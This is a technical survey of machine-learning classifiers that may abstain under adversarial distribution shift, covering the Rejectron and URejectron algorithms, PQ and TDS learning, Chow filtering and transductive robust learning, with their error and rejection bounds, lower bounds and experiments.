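Suppose the learner with training points at 1, 2.5, 4 and 7 chose h = [1.5, 6.5], while the true interval is [2, 5]. The batch has ten inputs. The attacker placed six at 6, where h is wrong. The other four, at 0.5, 3, 3.5 and 8, are legitimate. With ε = 0.2, Rejectron finds c = [2.5, 4], which agrees with h on the training points and disagrees with it on the six inputs at 6. It rejects everything from 1.5 up to 2.5 and everything above 4 up to 6.5. Any interval that fits the training data labels the four remaining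 inputs the same way h does, so the algorithm stops, having made no errors and rejected no legitimate inputs.

If the learner had started with h = [2.5, 4], which classifies 6 correctly, it would still have rejected the six inputs there, because another interval that fits the training data contains 6. Rejectron only reacts to errors that an attacker could exploit on a large scale. If the attacker had placed only one input at 6, the disagreement would have been 10% of the batch, below the threshold of 20%, and the learner with h = [1.5, 6.5] would have accepted the input and misclassified it.

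Searching through every classifier in the class for the best c sounds hopeless, but a single ERM call does it. The learner gives each candidate the score

$$s(c) = \mathrm{err}_{\tilde{x}}(h|_S, c) - \Lambda \cdot \mathrm{err}_{x}(h, c), \qquad \Lambda = n + 1,$$

where the first term is the share of the test batch x̃ that the learner still accepts and on which c and h disagree, and the second err is the share of the training inputs x on which they disagree. Even one disagreement on the training data costs (n + 1)/n, which is more than the first term can ever bring in. The classifier h itself scores zero, so the best candidate always agrees with h on all the training data.

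To find this candidate, the learner builds an artificial data set with n + 1 copies of each training input, labeled by h, and one copy of each test input it still accepts, labeled with the opposite of h's label. An ERM on these data disagrees with h on as many of these test inputs as it can without disagreeing on any training input, because disagreeing on one training input adds n + 1 errors, while disagreeing on test inputs removes at most n. The number of errors that c makes on the artificial data equals the number of accepted test inputs minus n · s(c), so the classifier with the fewest errors has the highest score. For n = 10,000, the data set has about 100 million examples, although a learner whose ERM accepts weights could use those instead of copies.

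Every round except the last removes more than a fraction ε of the batch from the accepted inputs, so there can be at most 1/ε such rounds.

### The guarantee against an attacker who sees everything

In the transductive version of the problem, the learner first trains h on n labeled examples from P. Then n true test inputs z arrive from the same distribution. The attacker sees the training data, z, f, h and the learner's code, and turns z into a batch x̃ by replacing any number of inputs with arbitrary ones. The learner then runs Rejectron on the batch to choose S. The adaptation rule Γ from the earlier game therefore does not change the base model's parameters and only determines which inputs the model may answer.

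Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if the class has VC dimension d and contains f, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of x and z,

$$\text{for every batch } \tilde{x}: \quad \mathrm{err}_{\tilde{x}}(h|_S) \le \varepsilon^* \;\text{ and }\; \mathrm{rej}_z(S) \le \varepsilon^*, \qquad \varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

The learner runs Rejectron with ε = ε*. For δ = 0.01, the formula gives the following bounds on each of the two rates:

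| Training examples, and equally many test inputs | d = 10 | d = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 17.0% | 53.5% |
| 100,000 | 5.9% | 18.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0% | 6.5% |

The bound on rejections applies to the true test inputs z, including those the attacker replaced. The unaltered inputs that the learner wrongly rejects therefore make up at most a share ε* of the batch. In total, the learner rejects at most ε* plus the share of inputs that the attacker altered. For example, if the attacker alters 30% of a million inputs and d = 10, the learner might reject 32% of the batch.

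A user who minds one kind of failure more than the other can choose a different ε. The errors then stay below ε, and the rejections below

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{2d}{\varepsilon}\log_2 2n + \log_2\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

For a million inputs and d = 10, this allows at most 1% errors with 4.2% rejections, or 5% errors with 0.8% rejections.

Rejectron's stopping condition limits the errors on accepted inputs. When it stops, any classifier in the class that agrees with h on the training data can disagree with h only on accepted inputs that make up at most a share ε of the batch, leaving aside the rejected inputs. The true rule f is one of those classifiers, because it is in the class by assumption and h makes no errors on the training data. So h's errors on accepted inputs make up at most a share ε of the batch. The learner doesn't need to know which classifier is f. This half of the proof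 holds for every training set and every batch.

Rejectron wrongly rejects few inputs. It never rejects a training input, because h and all the classifiers it finds agree on the training inputs. The true test inputs come from the same distribution, so Rejectron is unlikely to reject many of them without also rejecting a training input.

We can generate the training inputs and true test inputs by drawing 2n inputs from P and randomly splitting them in half. If a fixed rejection region contains s of the 2n inputs, the learner can use it only when all s land in the test half. The probability of this is at most 2<sup>−s</sup>, since the first lands there with probability 1/2 and each later one with a slightly smaller probability, given that the earlier ones did. For s = 20, this is less than one in a million.

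But the learner's region depends on the data and on what the attacker submits, so the proof has to cover every region the learner could end up with. Each region is determined by h and the T classifiers that Rejectron finds. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d can label 2n inputs in at most (2n)<sup>d</sup> ways, so there are at most (2n)<sup>d(T+1)</sup> different rejection patterns on these 2n inputs. The factor 2<sup>−s</sup> shrinks fast enough to outweigh this count.

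For n = 10,000 and d = 10, Rejectron rejects inputs in at most five rounds, which gives at most 20,000<sup>60</sup> patterns, or about 2<sup>857</sup>. The probability that any of them contains 864 or more true test inputs and no training inputs is below 2<sup>857−864</sup>, which is less than 1%. So the learner will almost certainly reject fewer than 864 (8.6%) of the 10,000 true test inputs. The 17% in the table is larger because the general formula rounds T + 1 up to 2/ε.

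### What an attacker gains by predicting the response

Rejectron has no private randomness, so an attacker can compute its response to any batch in advance. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Goldwasser and colleagues raised this point, arguing that an attacker with access to h should also have access to S and would choose inputs inside it, which would start the usual arms race.

The theorem already covers this attacker. With high probability over the training data and true test inputs, the bound holds for all possible batches at once, so even an attacker with perfect foresight can't find a batch that breaks it. A weaker theorem, guaranteeing only that each batch fixed in advance is harmless with high probability, would not rule out an attacker who looks at the data and picks a rare exception.

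An attacker who aims at S may find an input that the learner accepts and gets wrong, but the learner will recompute S once the batch contains many copies of it. If the copies exceed a share ε of the batch, the learner has reason to reject them, so the attacker does best to stay below that threshold.

The learner gains from seeing the batch and being able to abstain. This gain doesn't depend on secrecy, so the learner can publish its code, its data and h.

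A 2% bound on a batch of a million inputs still allows about 20,000 errors, which is too many for someone who needs to stop every malicious file. It also allows the attacker to get up to 20,000 legitimate inputs rejected, for instance by filling the batch with inputs close to them. The attacker can repeat this on every new batch.

The proof also holds if an attacker adds correctly labeled examples to the training data. These examples can only reduce the set of classifiers that fit the data, and f always remains in that set. The learner only needs to raise Λ above the new number of training examples.

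Rejectron is a PQ learner too, so its choice of S also works on future inputs from Q that weren't in the batch. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\mathrm{err}_Q \le 2\varepsilon^* \;\text{ and }\; \mathrm{rej}_P \le \varepsilon^*, \qquad \varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d \ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8 \ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

For a million examples, d = 10 and δ = 0.01, this means at most 6.8% errors and 3.4% rejections. The attacker is weaker in this version because it must choose Q before seeing h. A learner that faces several test distributions can mix samples from all of them, and from P, into one batch. The guarantee then covers each test distribution if the learner reduces its target ε in proportion to the number of them.

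### Lower bounds

The square root makes these bounds much worse than the d/n bound of ordinary learning, because halving the error takes about four times as much data instead of twice as much. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that no algorithm can avoid the square root for every class.

In their example, each rule gives label 1 to exactly d whole numbers. Training inputs come uniformly from the numbers 1 to 8n. Test inputs come uniformly from the first √(8dn) numbers, and the d numbers with label 1 lie at random among these. For d = 10 and n = 10,000, training inputs range up to 80,000 and test inputs up to 894. The training data contain about an eighth of those 894 numbers, so the learner has never seen about 790 of them. About nine of these unseen numbers have label 1, and the learner has no way to tell which.

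If the learner rejects all 790, it rejects about 1% of the training distribution. If it answers 0 on all of them, it makes errors on about 1% of the test distribution. If it answers 1, it is wrong almost every time. So it loses at least about 1% whatever it does, and this minimum loss shrinks like √(d/n). More test inputs wouldn't help, because the learner would face the same choice even if it knew the test distribution perfectly.

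The meta-review of the paper by Goldwasser and colleagues called the guarantees optimal for classes of bounded VC dimension. They do shrink with n at the optimal rate, up to logarithmic factors, but the constants in the upper and lower bounds are far apart. In the example above, the unavoidable loss is around 1%, while the PQ theorem allows errors and rejections to add up to 86%. The percentages in the theorems don't predict how Rejectron would perform on a real problem.

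A second lower bound, for the transductive setting, is of order √(d/min(m, n)), where m is the size of the test batch, so the learner needs a large batch as well as a large training set. The bound comes from an attack that hides repeated errors among repeated legitimate inputs. For a batch of 10,000 and d = 10, the attacker picks 316 of the true test inputs, all with label 0 and absent from the training data, and five unseen inputs with label 1. It submits 31 copies of each and fills the remaining places with an easy input.

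The learner sees 321 suspicious clusters of equal size. If it rejects them all, it loses 316 of the true test inputs, or 3.2%. If it answers 0 on all of them, it makes 155 errors, or 1.6% of the batch. With a batch of only 256, the same attack forces the learner to either reject 20% of the true inputs or get 8% of the batch wrong. A much larger training set doesn't change this if it still covers only a small part of the possible inputs.

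### URejectron, which ignores the labels

Rejectron compares every candidate with h. A variant called URejectron chooses S without using h or any labels. In each round, it looks for two classifiers in the class that agree on all the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs, and it rejects the inputs on which they disagree. It stops when no such pair disagrees on more than a fraction ε of the batch.

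The error bound follows as before, because h and f form one of the pairs. The formula for ε* is also the same as in the transductive theorem, and it holds for all true rules in the class at once. A developer can therefore run URejectron first and then combine the result with any classifier in the class with no training errors. URejectron doesn't need labels, so a developer can also use it for multiclass classification.

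URejectron has two drawbacks. Its ERM has to work on a richer class of all the disagreements between two classifiers. It also rejects some inputs whose labels are determined by the training labels. In the interval example, the labels at 2.5 and 4 imply that 3 has label 1, so Rejectron would accept any number of copies of 3. URejectron doesn't use those labels. It can compare a tiny interval around 3 with one far from all the data. Neither interval contains a training point, so the two classifiers agree on all the training inputs but disagree on 3. If 3 appears often enough in the batch, URejectron rejects it.

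Training one classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, and rejecting whatever it recognizes as a test input, isn't enough for the theorem. Suppose the class consists of halfspaces, which label everything on one side of a flat boundary 1 and everything on the other side 0. A dense cluster of attacked inputs may sit among the training inputs so that no single halfspace separates the two, even though two halfspaces that fit the training data disagree about the cluster.

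### The experiment with handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues nevertheless used this simple approach in their experiments, as the most basic, single-round form of URejectron. They trained one model to distinguish training inputs from test inputs and another to recognize letters, and rejected inputs that looked too much like test inputs. The training data were 56,000 images of eight lowercase letters from EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. They tried a random forest, which misclassified 3.6% of ordinary letters, and a small neural network, which misclassified 1.3%.

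Half of the adversarial test batch was 24,000 ordinary letters. To make the other half, for each letter the attacker took the first image that the classifier misclassified and made 3,000 near-copies of it. Each copy differed in a single pixel, by at most 4 of 256 brightness levels, so a filter that caught only exact duplicates would have missed the copies. A second batch mixed ordinary lowercase letters with capitals, which the classifiers had not been trained on.

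On both batches, a suitable threshold gave few errors among the accepted inputs and few rejections of ordinary letters. For comparison, they ran SelectiveNet, a leading neural network with an option to abstain, which chooses where to answer from the training data alone:

| Inputs | SelectiveNet rejected | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary lowercase letters | 21.08% | 0.02% |
| Lowercase letters and capitals | 45.89% | 0.81% |
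| Batch with repeated adversarial letters | 24.04% | 76.78% |

SelectiveNet handled the capitals very well, rejecting almost nothing else beyond its usual share. So a learner can detect individually unfamiliar inputs without using the batch. The batch matters for the repeated letters, which look ordinary on their own and stand out only because there are so many of them.

The 76.78% figure probably describes the adversarial letters alone, because it is hard to reconcile with a batch in which half the letters are ordinary. SelectiveNet accepts about 79% of ordinary letters and classifies nearly all of them correctly. Even if it misclassified every adversarial letter it accepted, the error rate among accepted inputs in such a batch would be about 48%.

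*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) added an experiment in which a program learned to tell even digits from odd using only the digits 0 to 5. When the test included all ten digits, the simple version of URejectron mostly rejected 6 to 9.

We can learn little about the actual algorithms from these results, because the experiment used only a one-round version. The same reviewer of the paper by Goldwasser and colleagues considered that version the naive baseline against which they should have tested the real Rejectron and URejectron. The reviewer also found the attack too easy, since thousands of nearly identical images are simple to spot, and suggested blending pairs of misread images to get more varied ones. After the authors replied, the reviewer still wanted a test of the full method, if only on toy data. An attacker who planned around the distinguishing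 model might do much better against the one-round version, which the theorem doesn't cover. Chen and colleagues later tested URejectron with deep networks against stronger attacks.

The idea has also been useful outside security. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) names Rejectron as the main motivation for a practical test for harmful changes in a model's inputs.

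### What the theorems don't promise

A learner that makes few errors may still give few correct answers because, as Montasser notes, it may abstain on some or perhaps all of the test inputs. If an attacker alters every image in a batch, a learner that rejects the whole batch satisfies the theorem. This may be acceptable to a platform that sends rejected images to human moderators, because a person will then see the spam. But on the usual CIFAR-10 benchmark, where only correct answers count, the same learner could have a robust accuracy of 0%, even if the attacker's changes were imperceptible.

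The true rule f also has to stay the same and belong to the class. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of illegal images, where the correct label under US law depends only on the image, not on who submitted it or when. If the law changes after training, the old labels can mislead the learner, and agreement among classifiers that fit them doesn't prove their predictions correct. If f isn't in the class, the error proof fails because it relies on Rejectron considering f as a candidate. Label noise causes a similar problem and requires weaker guarantees.

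The ERM has to be exact for the same reason. Rejectron stops when the ERM finds no classifier in the class that disagrees with h on much of the batch, so if one exists and the ERM misses it, Rejectron stops too early. Ordinary neural network training is not guaranteed to find the best classifier, and an attacker might look for batches on which the search fails. Even for simple classes, exact ERM can be too slow, which is why later papers such as *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) and *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) look for other algorithms.

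The bound is also uninformative for the image classifiers that most published defenses use. These networks have millions of parameters and typically have VC dimensions in the millions or more. With d = n = 1,000,000, the bound on each rate exceeds 600%.

The protection against wrong rejections covers only inputs that resemble the training data, so it doesn't extend to people missing from that data. The learner may treat their inputs as it would an attacker's. Goldwasser and colleagues cite commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph and make far more mistakes on dark-skinned faces. Abstaining on those faces would reduce the errors but deny those people the service, so Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning in such cases. They recommend collecting more representative data or not using machine learning at all.

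## Efficient algorithms and label noise when the learner may abstain

Rejectron's guarantee assumes that the learner has an exact ERM and that the training labels contain no mistakes. Later algorithms do not need the ERM, but most require a well-behaved training distribution instead. Noisy labels are a harder problem because, for some classes, they cause losses that no amount of data or computing power can remove.

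### What the ERM has to do

Finding a classifier that fits clean data is often easy. For example, a halfspace that separates the 1s from the 0s is the solution to a system of linear inequalities, which computers solve quickly. But in Rejectron's artificial data set, the test inputs have the opposite of the base classifier's labels. Usually no classifier in the class fits all of these labels, so the ERM has to find the one with the fewest errors. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, point out that this problem is NP-hard even for very simple classes, so no known method solves every case quickly. Rejectron needs the ERM even when the training inputs follow a simple distribution such as a Gaussian.

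In PAC learning the labels are clean, and in agnostic learning they may be wrong in any way. Rejectron showed that PQ learning is no harder than agnostic learning. In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Adam Kalai and Varun Kanade proved that PQ learning is as hard as reliable learning, up to polynomial factors. A reliable learner has to cope with label noise on only one side. In the positive version, it must almost never answer 1 on an input labeled 0, and it must find nearly as many of the 1s as the best classifier in the class that never makes this mistake.

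### Slice-and-Dice

Kalai and Kanade's algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, uses a reliable learner to decide what to reject:

1. Train a classifier c on the labeled data.
2. Split the inputs into those that c labels 0 and those that it labels 1.
3. In the first part, build a data set with equal numbers of training inputs, which keep their labels, and test inputs, which all get label 1.
4. Run a positive reliable learner on these data, and reject every input in this part that the new classifier labels 1. Repeat with the remaining test inputs until few remain or the learner finds few more to reject.
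5. Do the same in the second part with 0 and 1 exchanged.

The true rule f makes no false positives on the data in step 3, because the training inputs carry f's labels and every test input has label 1. The reliable learner must therefore label about as many test inputs 1 as f does. The test inputs that f labels 1 are exactly those that c gets wrong in this part, so once the learner labels only a few of them 1, only a few errors can remain. The learner also rejects few training inputs, since false positives are rare and c made few errors in training.

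In the earlier interval example, the learner chose [1.5, 6.5] and the attacker put six inputs at 6. This interval assigns label 1 to the training points 2.5 and 4 and to the test inputs 3, 3.5 and the six copies of 6. The learner looks for an interval that contains both training points and as few of these test inputs as possible. The interval [2.5, 4] leaves out all six copies of 6, so the learner rejects them. The learner keeps 3 and 3.5 because any interval that contains 2.5 and 4 also contains them.

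Splitting the inputs first is essential. Suppose the class is halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin, and the training inputs are two opposite points, u and −u. The test batch also contains v and −v, whose labels the training data don't determine. Every such halfspace puts u and −u on opposite sides, and likewise v and −v, so none can separate the new pair from the old one. After the split, each part contains only one point from each pair, and a halfspace can separate those two points.

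Kalai and Kanade also proved the converse, that any PQ learner can be used to build a reliable learner. For a positive reliable learner, the PQ learner receives the inputs labeled 0 as training data and the inputs labeled 1 as the test batch. The reliable learner then answers 0 wherever the PQ learner does, and 1 wherever the PQ learner answers 1 or abstains. Therefore, no algorithm can reduce PQ learning to an easier task than reliable learning.

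That task can still be very hard. A conjunction is a rule such as "the email mentions a prize and doesn't mention the recipient's name", and it is easy to learn from clean labels. A DNF formula answers 1 if at least one of its s conjunctions does. If such a formula defines spam, none of its conjunctions flags legitimate email, and one of them catches at least 1/s of the spam. A reliable learner for conjunctions would find a rule about as good, and standard methods could combine many such rules into an accurate spam filter. A fast PQ learner for conjunctions would therefore give a fast way to learn DNF formulas, a problem that has been open since 1984 and that Klivans and colleagues still described as open in 2026.

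PQ learning can also be easier than agnostic learning, as it is for parity rules, which label an input by whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd. From clean labels, a learner can work out the label of any input that is a sum of training inputs and reject all others. Learning parities from noisy labels is hard enough that several cryptographic systems rely on the difficulty.

### Assuming a Gaussian

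A second way to avoid the ERM is to assume that the training inputs follow a known, simple distribution, while still allowing any test distribution. Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan did this in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* and gave the first complete PQ algorithms whose running time is polynomial in the dimension d at any fixed accuracy. For halfspaces with clean labels and Gaussian training inputs, the time is d<sup>O(log 1/ε)</sup>, whereas earlier algorithms took time exponential in some power of d.

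In the simplest case, the boundary passes through the origin, and the learner can estimate its direction very precisely from labeled Gaussian data. The learner can then reject the thin wedge of inputs on which two nearby directions would disagree, which contains only a tiny share of Gaussian inputs. It can do this before seeing any test inputs, so a gain in this case doesn't come from transduction.

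The batch becomes necessary when the boundary may lie far from the origin. Suppose inputs have 10,000 dimensions, and the true rule gives label 1 to those more than 6 units from the origin in some unknown direction w. Only about one training input in a billion lies there, so the training labels are all 0 and contain no information about w. The attacker, who knows w, places test inputs 7 units out in that direction. This increases the length of a typical input from 100 to about 100.2, which is well within the normal variation. But in a large batch, the altered inputs all lie unusually far out in the same direction, with an average squared distance along w of 49, compared with 1 for ordinary inputs.

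To look for such patterns, the algorithm finds, in each round, the low-degree polynomial whose average square over the remaining test inputs is largest relative to its average square over the training distribution. If this ratio is too high, there must be a cutoff for the squared polynomial above which test inputs are many times as common as training inputs. The algorithm rejects every test input above the cutoff and starts the next round. Wrong rejections stay rare because each rejected region contains a proportionally small share of training inputs.

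The main theorems assume independent draws from Q. With clean labels, the guarantee also covers an attacker who sees the batch and then replaces any number of its inputs, but with noisy labels it covers only independent draws.

For halfspaces with noisy labels, the running time is d raised to a power of about 1/ε<sup>4</sup>, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is polynomial in d for any fixed ε, but at ε = 10% the power is on the order of 10,000, which makes the algorithm impractical. The Gaussian assumption is also far from true of photographs.

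### Refusing the whole test distribution

Testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning) uses a coarser form of abstention, in which the learner either rejects the entire test distribution or accepts it and classifies every input. If it accepts, its error on the test distribution must be at most ε. It must accept if the training and test distributions are the same.

A PQ learner can easily serve as a TDS learner by refusing the whole test set whenever it would reject many of the inputs. Using a TDS learner as a PQ learner looks harder, because a refusal doesn't identify the inputs that caused it. Refusing the whole set may also be a poor defense, since an attacker who alters a few inputs might get everyone's inputs refused. Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan note that earlier TDS algorithms could refuse a test distribution that differed from the training distribution by much less than ε.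 Their algorithm tolerates differences of order ε.

Klivans and colleagues nevertheless proved that TDS learning and PQ learning are equivalent when the training distribution is arbitrary. Their reduction uses a TDS learner's refusals of whole batches to get information about single inputs. Suppose the TDS learner accepts a batch of 1,000 training inputs 99% of the time, but accepts only half the time when all 1,000 come from the test distribution. If the training inputs are replaced with test inputs one at a time, the acceptance rate falls by 49 points in total, so at least one replacement lowers it by 0.049 points or more. The PQ learner can put an unknown input in that position to get a very weak test of whether it came from the training or the test distribution.

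The PQ learner then combines many weak tests. Each test splits the inputs into two branches, and the learner runs the TDS algorithm again on the inputs in each branch. If the algorithm accepts, the learner uses the resulting classifier. If it refuses, the learner gets another weak test and splits the inputs again. Some branches eventually contain almost only test inputs, and the learner rejects those inputs. In branches where almost all the inputs come from the training distribution, the learner can give any label, because few test inputs will reach them.

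Because of the equivalence, the evidence that PQ learning is computationally hard also applies to TDS learning. For halfspaces and arbitrary training distributions, a fast TDS learner would yield a fast algorithm for learning intersections of many halfspaces. As of 2026, nobody knew a fast algorithm even for intersections of two. Giving up the ability to reject individual inputs therefore doesn't make the computation fundamentally easier.

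The proof doesn't cover a fixed training distribution such as a Gaussian, because the reduction runs the TDS learner on the part of the training distribution that reaches each branch, and part of a Gaussian is no longer a Gaussian. The proof does work for properties that also hold for each part, such as all inputs being bounded. The equivalence for fixed distributions remains open. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* mentions TDS results for special classes that have no PQ counterpart yet, although researchers have extended many other TDS results to PQ learning.

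A learner can also avoid the hardness if it may request the correct label of any input it chooses before seeing the test batch. For this setting, Klivans and colleagues gave a polynomial-time PQ learner for halfspaces under arbitrary distributions. Their learner requests labels for random Gaussian points, estimates the boundary from those labels and accepts only inputs far enough from it. If too few training inputs are far away, it first transforms the data to spread them out. Like the simplest Gaussian case, this method does not use the test batch, and for photographs it would require people to label random noise.

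### Iterative Chow filtering

The 2024 algorithm requires each rule f in the class to lie between two low-degree polynomials whose squared gap is small on average over the training distribution. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* requires only the average gap to be small, a weaker condition that holds at much lower degrees for several classes. The name refers to Chow parameters, each of which is the average of a classifier's output multiplied by a simple polynomial.

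The user chooses the highest acceptable rejection rate ρ on the training distribution, which sets a factor R = 1/ρ. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Fit a low-degree polynomial to the training labels and turn it into a classifier h.
2. Reject any input with an extreme value, meaning that some polynomial with a tiny average on the training inputs exceeds a large fixed bound there. This check and the following ones treat the inputs that h labels 1 and those it labels 0 separately.
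3. Among the polynomials with a tiny average on the training inputs, find the one with the largest average on the test inputs not yet rejected.
4. If this largest average is at most ε, stop.
5. Otherwise, find a cutoff above which test inputs are at least R times as common as training inputs. Reject everything above it and go back to step 3.

Each rejected region must be at least R = 1/ρ times as common in the test data as in the training data (20 times when ρ = 5%). Together, the rejected regions contain at most all of the test inputs, so they contain at most about a fraction ρ of the training inputs.

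When the algorithm stops, no suitable polynomial has an average on the accepted test inputs much larger than R times its average on the training inputs. Where h answers 0, the polynomial above f is at least 1 on every input h gets wrong, so its average over these answers bounds the errors. The polynomial is close to f on the training data, so its training average is close to h's training error. The same argument works where h answers 1. Errors are therefore at most about R times as frequent on the accepted test inputs as in training.

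To state the full bound, take the classifier in the class with the lowest sum of training and test errors, and call its two error rates λ<sub>train</sub> and λ<sub>test</sub>. Let e<sub>min</sub> be the lowest training error of any classifier in the class. Then the error on accepted test inputs is at most

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{test}} + \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\lambda_{\mathrm{train}} + e_{\min}\right) + \varepsilon.$$

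With clean labels, the first three quantities are zero and only ε remains. The table compares running times at a fixed accuracy and rejection rate, with d again the number of dimensions:

| Class of rules | Training distribution | Best earlier algorithm | Chow filtering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DNF formulas with s conjunctions | Uniform on strings of d bits | d to a power of about √s | d to a power of order (log s)² |
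| Sign of a quadratic polynomial | Uniform on strings of d bits | Exponential in d | Polynomial in d |
| Combinations of a fixed number of halfspaces | Log-concave | None | Polynomial in d |

The training distribution must be hypercontractive, which roughly means that low-degree polynomials rarely take values far above their average. Gaussians and all other log-concave distributions qualify. The theorem also assumes independent draws from a fixed Q, so, unlike Rejectron's guarantee, it doesn't directly cover an attacker who designs the whole batch after studying the training data.

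### Why label noise costs so much

In ordinary learning, if the best classifier in the class disagrees with 1% of the labels, a learner with enough data gets an error close to 1%. PQ learning is much more sensitive to noise. Suppose some classifier has an error of at most η on both the training and the test distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues found a class of VC dimension 1 for which, in the worst case, every learner's expected error and rejection rates add up to at least √(η/8). For η = 1%, that lower bound is about 3.5%.

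The square root arises because the attacker can concentrate on doubtful inputs. Suppose ten rare kinds of image each make up 1% of the training data, and the rest are everyday images. The labelers marked every image harmless, but one of the ten kinds is illegal, so the correct rule disagrees with 1% of the training labels. The test batch contains only the ten rare kinds, in equal proportions, and is scored against the correct labels.

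The learner can't tell from the data which kind is illegal. If it accepts all ten as harmless, it gets 10% of the batch wrong, and if it rejects all ten, it rejects 10% of the training distribution. If it accepts some and rejects the rest, the two rates still add up to 10% in expectation. A noise rate η of 1% therefore leads to a combined error and rejection of 10%, which is √η. More data would not help, because it would contain the same mistake.

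Rejectron comes within a constant factor of this limit if the learner knows η. Its usual penalty Λ for disagreeing with the base classifier on a training input could now rule out the true rule, so the learner uses a much smaller penalty, about 1/√η, which is 10 for η = 1%. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the error on any batch is then at most 2Λη + η = 21%, and the rejection rate at most 2/Λ = 20%, plus terms that shrink as the data grow. For independent draws from Q, the Chow filtering bound gives the same 21% error with only 10% rejections.

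These figures are bounds, and a real learner might do much better. But they make the guarantee nearly useless for tasks where the best available classifier still has an error rate of a few percent.

Random labeling mistakes do less harm. If each label is wrong with some probability below one half, the learner can use extra data to recover the correct labels and then run Rejectron as if there were no noise. However, the theorem requires on the order of 10<sup>13</sup> examples to clean 10,000 labels for a class of VC dimension 10 with 99% confidence.

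### Learning when to stop acting

*Learning When to Stop* extends PQ learning to tasks such as driving, where the learner makes a series of decisions and each one affects what it sees next. The learner has recordings of an expert in a training environment, including the expert's actions. It also has recordings of the same expert in the test environment, but without the actions, like dashcam footage that doesn't show how the driver steered. It must produce a policy, which chooses the actions, and a rule for when to stop. It must rarely stop in the training environment, and in the test environment it must perform nearly as well as the expert until it stops.

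The learner could run Rejectron separately at each of H steps, but the small error rates would add up. The resulting guarantee requires about H² times as many recordings, or a million times as many for a trip of 1,000 steps.

The SeqRejectron algorithm avoids this by judging the trip as a whole. It picks a base policy that fits all the training recordings and a small set of validators, which are other policies that also fit them. The car follows the base policy until a validator would choose a different action, and then it stops.

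The danger is that the base policy departs from the expert's before any validator disagrees with the base policy. If the expert's policy and 99 validators were drawn at random from the same distribution, then by symmetry the chance that the expert's policy would be the first of the 100 to differ from the base policy, with no ties, would be at most 1%. The real expert isn't a random draw, but the minimax theorem guarantees a way of choosing validator sets that achieves the same 1% bound on average over the test recordings, whichever fitting policy is the expert's. The number of validators doesn't depend on the length of the trip.

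If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the number of recordings needed grows like 1/ε². If the expert's actions are partly random, any learner that picks its base policy from the given class needs at least on the order of 1/ε³ recordings, even for a single decision. The best known guarantee for longer tasks may need 1/ε⁵. If the expert's policy isn't in the class, the guarantee for non-random policies weakens gradually as the best policy in the class departs from the expert's more often.

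The test environment may differ from the training environment in any way, but the recordings must be independent samples of the expert acting in it. The theorem therefore covers a car that moves from dry roads to a blizzard, but not an attacker who tampers with the recordings or stages a scene after studying the finished policy.

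## Guarantees for bounded perturbations when every input must be classified

All of these guarantees let the learner abstain. A learner that must answer every input needs a limit on the attacker, such as a set of allowed perturbations. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*, gave a simple learner for this case that sees the attacked batch and labels all of it with few errors. The guarantee holds only if the classes are further apart than robustness against the same attacker would normally require. In 2021 the best bound for static models was exponentially worse, but theorists closed that gap in August 2026.

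### The inverse perturbation set

The perturbation set U(x) contains everything the attacker can turn a clean input x into. The learner has the reverse problem, since it receives some z and doesn't know which x the attacker started from. The inverse perturbation set

$$U^{-1}(z) = \{x : z \in U(x)\}$$

contains every clean input that could have produced z. If the attacker can move an input by a distance of at most γ, then U(x) is a ball of radius γ around x, and U<sup>−1</sup>(z) is a ball of the same radius around z. The two sets can also look quite different. If the attacker can delete one word from an email, U(x) contains shorter emails than x, while U<sup>−1</sup>(z) contains longer ones than z.

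The learner receives n labeled training examples and n unlabeled test inputs. From a given class with two labels, it returns any classifier h that meets two conditions:

1. For every training input, h gives the correct label to the whole inverse perturbation set.
2. For every test input z, h gives z and the whole of U<sup>−1</sup>(z) the same label, whichever label that is.

With γ = 1, for example, a test input at 4 rules out every classifier that changes its label between 3 and 5.

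The learner is not given the clean input x, but x must lie in U<sup>−1</sup>(z) because the attacker made z from it. By the second condition, h gives x and z the same label, so it misclassifies z only if it also misclassifies x. The attack therefore adds no errors to those h makes on the clean test inputs, which come from the same distribution as the training inputs.

If the training inputs are clean, this argument requires only that h label them correctly. With the stricter first condition, the argument also holds when the attacker has perturbed the training inputs but left their labels correct. The clean version of each training input lies in that input's inverse perturbation set, so h labels the clean version correctly even though the learner never sees it.

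### The realizable theorem

The theorem assumes that some classifier in the class is correct on every clean input and on every other input that the attacker could turn into the same thing. When the attacker moves inputs by at most γ, this means that the classifier is correct everywhere within 2γ of the clean inputs. This classifier always meets both conditions, so the learner has something to return. If the class has VC dimension d, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the clean data, every classifier the learner could return has an error on the attacked batch of at most

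$$\frac{d \log_2(2n) + \log_2(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

For d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, this is about 1.5%.

The proof counts labelings, as the proof for Rejectron does. The 2n clean inputs fall at random into a training half and a test half, so a labeling that is wrong on s of them fits the training half with probability at most 2<sup>−s</sup>. The class can label 20,000 inputs in fewer than 2<sup>143</sup> ways. The probability that any of these labelings fits the training half and makes 150 or more errors in the test half is therefore below 2<sup>143−150</sup>, or less than 1%.

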